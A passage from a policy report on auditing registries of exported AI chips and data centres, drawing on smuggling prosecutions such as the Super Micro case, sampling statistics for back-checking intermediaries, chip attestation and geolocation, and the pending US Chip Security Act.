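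Covering Katy News reports a Texas case in which Alan Hao Hsu acknowledged in writing that AI chips must not leave the country without a licence, but exported them with papers that called them "Computer Servers". His company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina. A seller would have learned more from visiting the company's office than from Hsu's signature, because the company operated from a vacant suite with a fake address. Another warning sign was that the company had been inactive for about ten years when it started buying chips in October 2024. It also had almost no assets, and more than $50 million of its funding came from companies and people with links to China, a US attorney said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

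Under the knowledge standard, a seller that sees no red flags and has no other reason to learn about the building can truthfully declare that it knows of no diversion, even if the registry entry is false. A registry office should therefore ask sellers to list the checks they made, rather than to declare that they know of nothing wrong.

Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they are. BIS can fine these resellers on its own authority, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to bring charges and, usually, another government to extradite the suspect. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracking chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without help from that company's government. The threat of punishment is therefore probably weakest for small foreign resellers, among whom the risk of diversion may be high.

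### Why errors come in clusters

One intermediary often vouches for many entries. An agent who does not ask one client for identification probably does not ask the others, and a bribed auditor may pass every site owned by the same smuggler. The resulting errors are clustered rather than spread evenly through the registry.

Suppose 20 intermediaries each vouch for 50 entries in a registry of 1,000, and one of them is corrupt and all 50 of its entries are ghosts. An auditor who picks three intermediaries at random and checks all 150 of their entries has only a 15 per cent chance of including the corrupt one. The auditor will also estimate the share of ghosts in the registry as either zero or a third, when the true share is 5 per cent. If the auditor instead draws 57 entries at random from the whole registry, the chance of finding at least one ghost is 95 per cent.

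The registry should record who vouched for each entry, so that an office that finds a fake entry can check the others from the same intermediary. It should also record who owns each intermediary, because a dishonest one could otherwise avoid these checks by splitting its clients among several companies.

### The Super Micro indictment

A US criminal case involves most of these problems. In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stresses that the company is not a defendant. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no court has tested the allegations against the other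 two.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and false records named the company as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company. A shipping company repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

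Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At roughly $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the export-audit estimate, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, although servers contain other expensive parts. CNAS used about that number of smuggled chips as its threshold for an inspection programme. The programme allows six months to detect a diversion of that size, but the alleged diversion took about three weeks.

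Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. As Company-1's purchases grew, they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and working with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. He allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all its purchases.

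The defendants allegedly also prepared thousands of non-working replica servers. According to the Department of Justice, they staged some in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and later used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, which was due in December, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

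Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*) after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. In November 2026, Singapore's authorities said they were investigating possible false declarations about server purchases (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

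Super Micro's inquiries illustrate the limits of reviews by an interested party. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company gave few details of the findings. An earlier review, in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already running, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of a diversion.

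Eleven transactions would have been too few even if the reviewer had chosen them at random and recognised every diversion among them. If 10 per cent of a large number of transactions were diversions, a random sample of 11 would include none of them 31 per cent of the time. After 11 clean results, the reviewer could say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 24 per cent of the transactions were diversions.

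The alleged methods suggest several changes to an inspection. An inspector should check the findings of any earlier audit by the seller, since the same replicas could be shown at both visits. The inspector could also demand, with little warning, the warehouse's camera recordings from the previous two weeks and look for people relabelling boxes. Thousands of expensive servers still boxed months after delivery are suspicious in themselves, because most buyers want to use them.

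If prosecutors are right, compliance staff noticed a problem, and executives with an interest in the sales got around the holds. A regulator could require sellers to report every hold on a large order directly to it, along with who lifted the hold and why. Nobody involved in the sale should choose the auditor or the rooms the auditor sees.

### Back-checking what intermediaries have passed

An office can use attestations without trusting them by tracing a random sample of the entries that intermediaries have confirmed. Suppose intermediaries check all 1,000 entries in a registry, confirm 980 and fail 20. If they are right, 2 per cent of the entries are bad. The office then traces 100 of the 980 confirmed entries, chosen at random, and finds that 8 are bad.

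If 8 per cent of the sample is bad, about 78 of the 980 passed entries are probably bad (0.08 × 980 = 78.4). Adding the 20 that the intermediaries failed gives 98.4 bad entries, or 9.8 per cent of the registry. In general:

corrected bad share = (F + P × b/m) / (F + P)

Here F is the number of entries the intermediaries failed, P the number they passed, m the number of back-checks, and b the number of bad entries those back-checks found.

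With 8 bad entries in 100 back-checks, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 3.5 to 15.2 per cent. Applying that interval to the 980 passed entries and adding the 20 failures gives a range of about 5 to 17 per cent for the whole registry. The true share could therefore be well below or above 9.8 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be the 2 per cent that the intermediaries reported. With 400 back-checks and the same proportion of bad entries, the range would narrow to about 8 to 12 per cent.

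The back-checks also measure how well the intermediaries detect bad entries. The intermediaries found 20 of about 98, so their sensitivity is around 20 per cent, with a range of roughly 12 to 37 per cent. At that level, their work adds almost nothing to the estimate of the share of bad entries in the registry. An office that ignored them and traced 100 entries drawn from the whole registry would typically find about 10 bad ones, which would give a range of 5 to 18 per cent for that share.

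Better intermediaries would narrow the range. If they had correctly failed 80 entries and passed 920, and 100 back-checks of the passed entries had found only 2 bad ones, the estimate would again be 9.8 per cent. But the range would be only about 8 to 14 per cent, because the intermediaries would already have found most of the bad entries. The office can use such results to decide whether an intermediary's attestations are worth collecting.

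The calculation assumes that all 20 failed entries are really bad. The office should check all of them, since there are so few. If 5 prove to be genuine, the corrected share falls to 9.3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the back-checks find every bad entry. If they find only 70 per cent of them, the sample probably contained about 11.4 bad entries rather than the 8 found, and the corrected share rises to 13.2 per cent.

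The office should draw the sample only after the intermediaries have submitted their results, so they cannot take special care over the entries it will check. The back-checker should also use different evidence from the first auditor, or both could accept the same replicas.

Because errors cluster, the sample should include entries from every intermediary. Suppose ten intermediaries each passed 98 entries and the office back-checks ten from each. If it finds 8 bad entries, all from one intermediary, it is practically impossible that this happened by chance. The office should then trace that intermediary's other 88 entries. The clean results from the other nine give some reassurance about their remaining entries, but ten clean back-checks are not enough to clear any one intermediary, because about a quarter of its entries could still be bad.

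Back-checks also deter dishonesty if a penalty follows. If the office back-checks 10 per cent of passed entries and recognises 70 per cent of the bad ones it checks, an intermediary that passes one ghost has a 7 per cent chance of being caught. If the intermediary cares only about money, the penalty would have to exceed about $143,000 ($10,000/0.07) to outweigh a $10,000 bribe. An intermediary that passes 20 ghosts has a 77 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The deterrent is therefore weakest against a single large fraud, so the office should back-check the largest sites more often.

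### Accredited auditors and who hires them

Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal for accredited private auditors, BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or exempt importers from needing a licence if they hired an approved auditor. The auditor would carry out inspections under a BIS-approved plan and report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

The auditors could be large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, or new specialist companies. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months and that running it well would take 6 to 14 staff. Using auditors would appeal to BIS because it has so few inspectors. The number of auditors would also grow with the market for chips, whereas the number of inspectors depends on BIS's budget.

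Auditors would have a conflict of interest because importers would choose and pay them. Competition will probably lower prices, as Aarne and Grunewald expect, but an importer with something to hide also values an auditor who finds nothing, and even an honest importer prefers one who causes little trouble. Manufacturers that audited their own customers would have a second conflict, since a bad report could reduce their future sales.

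The proposal's main safeguards are accreditation, BIS approval of audit plans, and penalties for auditors who do not follow them. These would stop unqualified firms from selling certificates, and should prevent auditors from skipping visits if BIS can find out. They are less effective against an auditor who makes every planned visit but accepts whatever the importer shows. Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed the regulator's approval, but still missed most violations when factories chose and paid them.

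BIS could keep using private auditors but assign an accredited one to each site at random and pay them from a common fund, financed by a fee on importers. BIS staff would back-check a random tenth of the visits. At the inspection rate in the proposal, this would mean about 84 back-checks a year per million chips, costing roughly $250,000 if each cost the same as an audit visit. That would add little to the cost of the audits, but 84 visits would be a noticeable burden for an agency that makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all goods. Importers would lose the right to choose an auditor they trust with their secrets, so they should be able to object if the assigned auditor is a direct competitor.

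California took a more modest step with AB 1405, its 2026 law on AI auditors. The bill's 2025 text requires auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out an AI audit that state law requires. The agency publishes a list of enrolled auditors and accepts reports of misconduct from the public. Auditors must give the audited company a written report and must not knowingly misrepresent material facts in it.

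With enrolment, a regulator knows who the auditors are and whistleblowers have somewhere to complain, but unlike accreditation, it does not show that an auditor is competent. The audited company can also still choose and pay its auditor. The list of auditors is itself a registry, and a dishonest developer could enrol a friendly firm or invent one. The agency could trace a random sample of enrolled auditors to real offices and staff, and repeat some of their audits.

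## Checking a registry of chips and their owners

Chips are harder to trace than companies or buildings because they are small, valuable and easy to move. A server with eight AI chips fits in a van and, at about $50,000 a chip, is worth roughly $400,000. If its owner sells it, the buyer can have it running in another country within a month, while the registry still shows the old address.

The serial number, which the maker assigns at the factory, should stay the same for the life of the chip. Everything else in the entry can change independently. Suppose Tarn Hill owns 8,000 chips, rents the hall at Quarry Road from a host and sells the computing time to a drug company. If Tarn Hill moves the servers to another host, the recorded address is out of date but the recorded owner is still correct. If it sells them to a bank and leases them back to raise cash, the recorded owner is out of date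 even though the servers haven't moved. If another customer replaces the drug company, the site and owner stay the same. A registry should therefore record a separate date for each of these claims, so that an auditor can count the errors in each.

It also helps to give each chip its own entry. If a single entry covers all 8,000 chips and Tarn Hill sells 3,000, that one entry is partly wrong. With an entry for each chip, 3,000 entries are wrong and 5,000 are correct, so the share of wrong entries equals the share of chips whose owner is recorded wrongly.

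### From the chip maker to the data centre

Some customers buy AI chips directly from a designer such as Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from a builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or buy from a reseller supplied by a large distributor, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. Chips that go through a reseller are sold the most times, and a chip's registry entry can become outdated at each sale.

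Suppose the maker registers one of Tarn Hill's future chips on the day it leaves the factory and names the server builder as its first owner. That entry is probably right, because the maker has just tested the chip and sent the invoice. The builder mounts the chip in a server with its own serial number and sells the server to a distributor. If the builder reports only the server's number, the office cannot tell which chips are in it. The distributor stores the server for a few weeks, then sells it to a reseller abroad, who sells it to Tarn Hill. This last sale is the most important one for the registry to record, but it is also the least likely to be reported, because the reseller may be a small firm that has never dealt with the country running the registry.

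The entry can go stale again at Quarry Road. A technician may send a failed chip for repair and get a different one back, or Tarn Hill may sell its old chips when a faster generation arrives. An auditor who finds a stale entry should note the last stage at which it was correct. If ten stale entries were all last correct at the same distributor, that distributor is probably not reporting its sales. If they were last correct at ten different sites, the rules for owners need attention.

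### Ways to check a registered chip

The table compares five checks. The ratings come from Avellar and Grunewald, who considered how hard it would be for a state-backed buyer, a company using shell firms and a professional smuggler to evade each check. The ratings are untested predictions. The paper gives a cost in dollars only for the signal check.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Cost | Rating |
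|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | The papers from maker to site agree | Forged papers and unreported resales | Staff time, much of which software could save | Low |
| Site inspection | The sampled machines were there that day | Good replicas; later moves | About $3,000 a visit, on the earlier reconstruction of the export-audit estimate | High |
| Directed video | Staff could show the requested machines on camera | Replicas and synthetic video | Staff time and suitable cameras, but no travel | Medium |
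| Random return | The owner could produce a named chip within a day or two | Relabelled chips | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | High |
| Signal delay | The chip answered from within a certain distance | Chips in storage, in transit or switched off | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High |

In document tracing, a reviewer compares the licence, shipping and warehouse papers for randomly chosen chips. BIS already has the legal power to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically the agency does so. They expect the method to work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, since a reseller abroad may not share its records. Document tracing is still worth doing first because it is cheap and helps inspectors decide where to go.

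A site inspection can expose a false entry even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers. If Tarn Hill's building has neither the space nor the power for anything like 8,000 chips, the inspector can tell that the entry needs investigating without reading any labels. Avellar and Grunewald would let suspicious results from the cheaper checks trigger some of these visits.

An auditor can avoid travelling by using a directed video walkthrough, in which an employee of the data centre carries a camera and follows instructions to go to a certain rack, open a certain server and show its serial numbers. The auditor can also ask the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This rules out an old recording, but software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cameras that cryptographically sign the footage with the time and place, which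 would make faking it harder but not impossible. A remote auditor also can't plug a test device into a server, so a good replica is more likely to pass than in an in-person inspection.

Fixed cameras are an alternative for high-risk sites. The IAEA uses them to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors installed them at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other.

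In a random return, BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Data centres already replace failed chips, and BIS could lend a replacement while it examines the original. Embassies would bear the larger burden because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

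A handful of requests can expose a large sale. If Tarn Hill had secretly sold 3,000 of its 8,000 chips, five random requests would include at least one missing chip about 90 per cent of the time. Meeting the deadline is weaker evidence of a chip's location. Southern China is a few hours by air from Singapore, so a smuggler with help in China might get one chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the package. BIS could also ask for several chips from the same site on the same day, which would be harder to bring back than one.

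### Serial-number stickers and cryptographic attestation

The owner could also send back a different chip with the requested number stuck to it. Anyone can print a sticker, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move real ones. Cryptographic attestation checks a secret key inside the chip, which is much harder to copy. Each advanced AI chip has its own key. The inspector's device sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the device checks the signature against a public key from the maker. A replica fails because it has no key, and a genuine chip with the wrong sticker fails because it has the wrong key. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, because the random number is new.

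Each registry entry should hold the chip's public key along with its serial number. Without the key, an inspector could confirm that a chip is genuine but not that it is the one listed in the registry.

Cryptographic attestation takes longer than reading a serial number off a sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers and confirming with attestation. Attestation works only if the chip has power. In a warehouse full of boxed servers, the inspector would have to plug some of them in or leave those entries unresolved.

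An operator might also try to relay the test. A replica at Quarry Road could pass the random number over the internet to the real chip in another country, which could sign it and send back a valid answer. The inspector can prevent this by cutting the server's outside connections during the test. Even then, the inspector can't tell from the answer who owns the chip.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

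By timing the answer, the verifier can also use this test to find the chip's maximum distance. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the random number and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. If the landmark server is in Singapore, the verifier can then rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

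An owner can delay the reply to blur a chip's position, but the delay only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, a smuggler needs a faster connection than the regulator expects. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so a regulator has to allow for slow replies, and a smuggler with a private fibre line could use that allowance to reply from farther away. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the times it reports. Avellar and Grunewald would place many landmarks near high-risk countries and compare the results with registered addresses.

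The annual cost works out at $2.50 to $12.50 per chip for a million chips. The cost per chip falls as the number of chips grows, because the landmarks cost about the same however many chips they test. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest way to track chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A basic prototype has worked on H100 chips, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips.

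The method can't measure a chip until someone installs and connects it, so it doesn't detect a smuggler who diverts a shipment between the port and the data centre. A chip that sends no signal could equally be in a warehouse, broken or switched off for maintenance. Its registry entry therefore stays unresolved until an auditor finds the chip some other way.

The auditor can use the results of the signal test to design a stratified sample. Suppose a registry lists a million chips, of which 900,000 answer from roughly the right place and 100,000 are silent. The auditor looks for 300 of the silent chips and cannot find 60, which suggests that about 20,000 silent chips are missing. The auditor also inspects 100 of the chips that answered and finds them all. By the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of the answering group, or 27,000 chips, could still be somewhere other than where their signals indicate,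 so the auditor must keep inspecting chips that pass the signal test. If the auditor inspected 1,000 of them and found them all, the limit would fall to about 2,700.

### Comparing the registry with sales totals

All these checks start from a registered serial number, so they cannot find a chip that nobody registered. Sales records from chip makers can. If the office knows how many chips makers sold into a country, it can subtract those that owners have lawfully exported or scrapped and compare the rest with the registry:

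unaccounted chips = sold − exported − scrapped − registered + bad entries

Bad entries are those whose chip is not in the country. They make the number of chips unaccounted for look smaller than it is, so the office has to add them back. Suppose makers sold a million chips into a country, and owners lawfully exported 25,000 and scrapped 15,000. That leaves 960,000, but the registry lists only 930,000, so 30,000 seem to be unaccounted for. An auditor then traces 1,000 random entries and finds that 30 of the chips are not there. If 3 per cent of the whole registry is bad, about 27,900 entries describe absent chips, and the real number unaccounted for is about 57,900. Allowing for sampling error, it is between about 49,000 and 70,000.

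The total does not show where the missing chips are. Some may be running in an unregistered data centre in the same country, while smugglers may have taken others abroad. If makers supply serial numbers as well as totals, the office can list the missing chips and ask the last known buyer of each one where it went. Serial numbers would also reveal duplicate entries and registered numbers that no maker issued, which are probably ghost entries or typing errors. The comparison would still miss any chips that a factory made but did not record.

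Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows the value and the limits of such a comparison. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment on site, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. It does not prove smuggling, because chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States. The company says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the authorities, Infobae reports.

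### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to a median of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Faster chips count as more than one H100, so the estimated number of chips is lower, at about 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. The number of chips would matter more to a registry office, because its registry would have one entry per chip.

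Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. If a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, the true total is four times the known number. Epoch AI used a quarter as its median, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but also considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

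The second estimate draws on reporters' interviews with dealers inside China who sell banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then allowed for sales that bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first estimate.

Two cases, the alleged Super Micro scheme and the gap at Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89 per cent) in the first route's estimate. No court has decided how many chips either case involved. Other published estimates are similar. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. But the ChinaTalk figure and Epoch AI's second route both build on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

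According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant next to the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of known allegations, which come to about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, unless many of the allegations are false or exaggerated.

If a worldwide registry existed, a random sample could give a much narrower range than Epoch AI's, whose top is more than five times its bottom. If an auditor traced 1,000 random chips and found 30 in the wrong country, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 4.3 per cent, so its top would be only about twice its bottom. The auditor would not have to guess how many smugglers had escaped detection, but would have to recognise every diverted chip in the sample.

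### How many checks BIS makes

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in the two years to September 2023, or about 1,500 a year. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, and two US-based agents who travelled to other countries. These numbers come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia or Belarus. Congress has since given BIS money to hire more officers. The private-audit proposal's 840 inspections a year for each million chips would be more than half the number of checks BIS recorded annually for all goods.

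Of the 2,988 checks, 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of these favourable and 38 unfavourable, which means there were signs of a violation. The other 94 were unverified, because officers could not find the company, see the goods or get cooperation. The share of bad cases among the 676 was between 5.6 per cent, if every unverified case was innocent, and 19.5 per cent, if none was. Both figures apply only to shipments that BIS had picked as risky.

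BIS argued that a failure rate of almost 20 per cent showed its checks were effective. The rate does show that the specialists found suspicious shipments, but it doesn't measure how many others they missed. Their methods varied a good deal. One specialist searched transactions up to a year old, and another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and most did not say whether they used BIS's guidelines for choosing targets. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

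The record-keeping would also make it hard to re-examine old checks. In 111 of the 157 files the inspector general's staff reviewed (71 per cent), the main database lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. The 71 per cent doesn't apply to all BIS checks, because the reviewers took every unfavourable and unverified case but only 25 favourable ones, chosen by judgement.

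Follow-up was uneven as well. BIS opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. It left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off an internal watch list and took almost two years to add one of the others. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused because it thought an arbitrary target would encourage officers to rush. But BIS could use the sample-size formula to set a target that isn't arbitrary.

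A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), appeared in June and covers post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 of these checks in financial years 2020 to 2024, when there were more than 9.3 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the May report because most American exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. The ratio therefore exaggerates the shortage of checks, but 642 is still a small number unless controlled goods make up a very small share of exports.

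The annual number rose from 62 in the 2022 financial year to 238 in the 2023 financial year, which began in October 2022, the month BIS adopted its policy on blocked checks. The increase fits the reports of better Chinese cooperation, although the end of pandemic travel restrictions probably helped too.

At the time of the audit, 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the database. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results for approval. BIS guidance allows ten days to submit a favourable result and five to submit an unfavourable one, yet half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to put Chinese parties on the watch list in 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors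 because the database cannot send reminders.

BIS accepted both of the report's recommendations on supervision but disagreed that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of it. The two audits cover every kind of controlled good and give no failure rate for AI chips. A registry audit would count the 23 missing visits, 3.6 per cent of the total, as unresolved entries.

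### Inventories from approved data centres

An inspector also needs an up-to-date list of what should be on the site. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that Data Center Validated End Users must still keep inventory logs and submit half-yearly reports. Ordinary export record-keeping rules do not require these logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the duty to other owners.

Such reports would give BIS a starting list for a sample, but they are attestations by the operator. If an operator sells chips the day after it reports, BIS may not learn of the sale for almost six months, even if the operator is honest. BIS could ask to see the current log at the start of an unannounced visit and compare it with the last report. Every chip that has left since that report should have a sales or repair record.

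### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that is exported. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. This version defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include software, hardware and physical measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them. If it accepted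 attestations alone, owners would in effect be vouching for themselves.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version lists "periodic" on-site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back or borrow some before the audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise but is right about the wording. However, "periodic" does not rule out random dates, so the Commerce Department could require them in its own rules, arguing that an inspection the owner can prepare for is not "reliable verification".

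The deadlines have also grown longer. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, which the committee's version extended to one year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. A June revision kept the one-year deadline for the first mechanisms (House Rules Committee, 2026).

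The March version of the bill has a stricter reporting rule than an earlier text that the House Select Committee on China published. Under the earlier text, a licence holder had to report only if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March version would require a report whenever the mechanism still fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that nobody has diverted the chip. The regulator would then learn about a chip that stops responding, which its owner could have left unreported under the earlier text.

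The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a registry of every exported advanced chip, recording its location and end user. Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory. Without it, the department could inspect the sites it knows about but could not draw a random sample of all exported chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had said from the start that the technology existed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do what the bill requires. He concedes that they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

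A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence against the charge of infeasibility. The bill's text is better evidence because it permits inspections and inventories, which regulators have used for decades. The industry's objection is stronger against location signals, since a working prototype does not show how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

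On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for identifying and locating chips, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a modest number, since Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000.

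Nvidia has a conflict of interest when it audits its own customers, as any manufacturer would, and its earlier visits did not always establish whether chips had been smuggled. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists 2,400 chips handled by the same broker among those allegedly smuggled. BIS could use Nvidia's data as a first screen and inspect a random sample of the chips that pass.

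The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported a plan to add it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate text contained it by November, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to keep it in the final package, with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than half a century.

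The Act would help the government find chips but would not let it switch off smuggled ones. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. Under that law, owners would need a licence to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If that worked, an unregistered chip would be of little use to its owner, so buyers would have their own reason to report a sale.

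## Checking a registry of data centres

A data centre is much easier to find than the chips inside it. It doesn't move, and its owner needs land, permits and a large electricity connection, so local authorities and utilities hold records about it. Satellites also photograph it. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Tarn Hill's 8,000 chips and the equipment around them would need nearly 12 megawatts (MW), or about 16 MW with cooling. An auditor can often tell without a visit whether anything at 12 Quarry Road could use that much power.

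But a suitable building doesn't prove the rest of the entry. It might hold older chips, ordinary web servers or empty racks, and satellite images can't distinguish real servers from replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. The images also can't show who rents the machines. To confirm the chips, an inspector still has to go inside and test them, as for a chip registry.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, though in practice they would monitor both chips and buildings. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Their objection is strongest against searches for undeclared sites, since an auditor checking a declared site already has its address.

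### Claims that go out of date

A data centre's address rarely changes, but most other claims in its entry can. The table shows how each claim becomes outdated and how much an auditor can learn about it from outside.

| Claim | What makes it stale | Evidence from outside | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction stage | Delays, pauses, extra buildings | Dated satellite images, building permits | A finished building that has no power yet |
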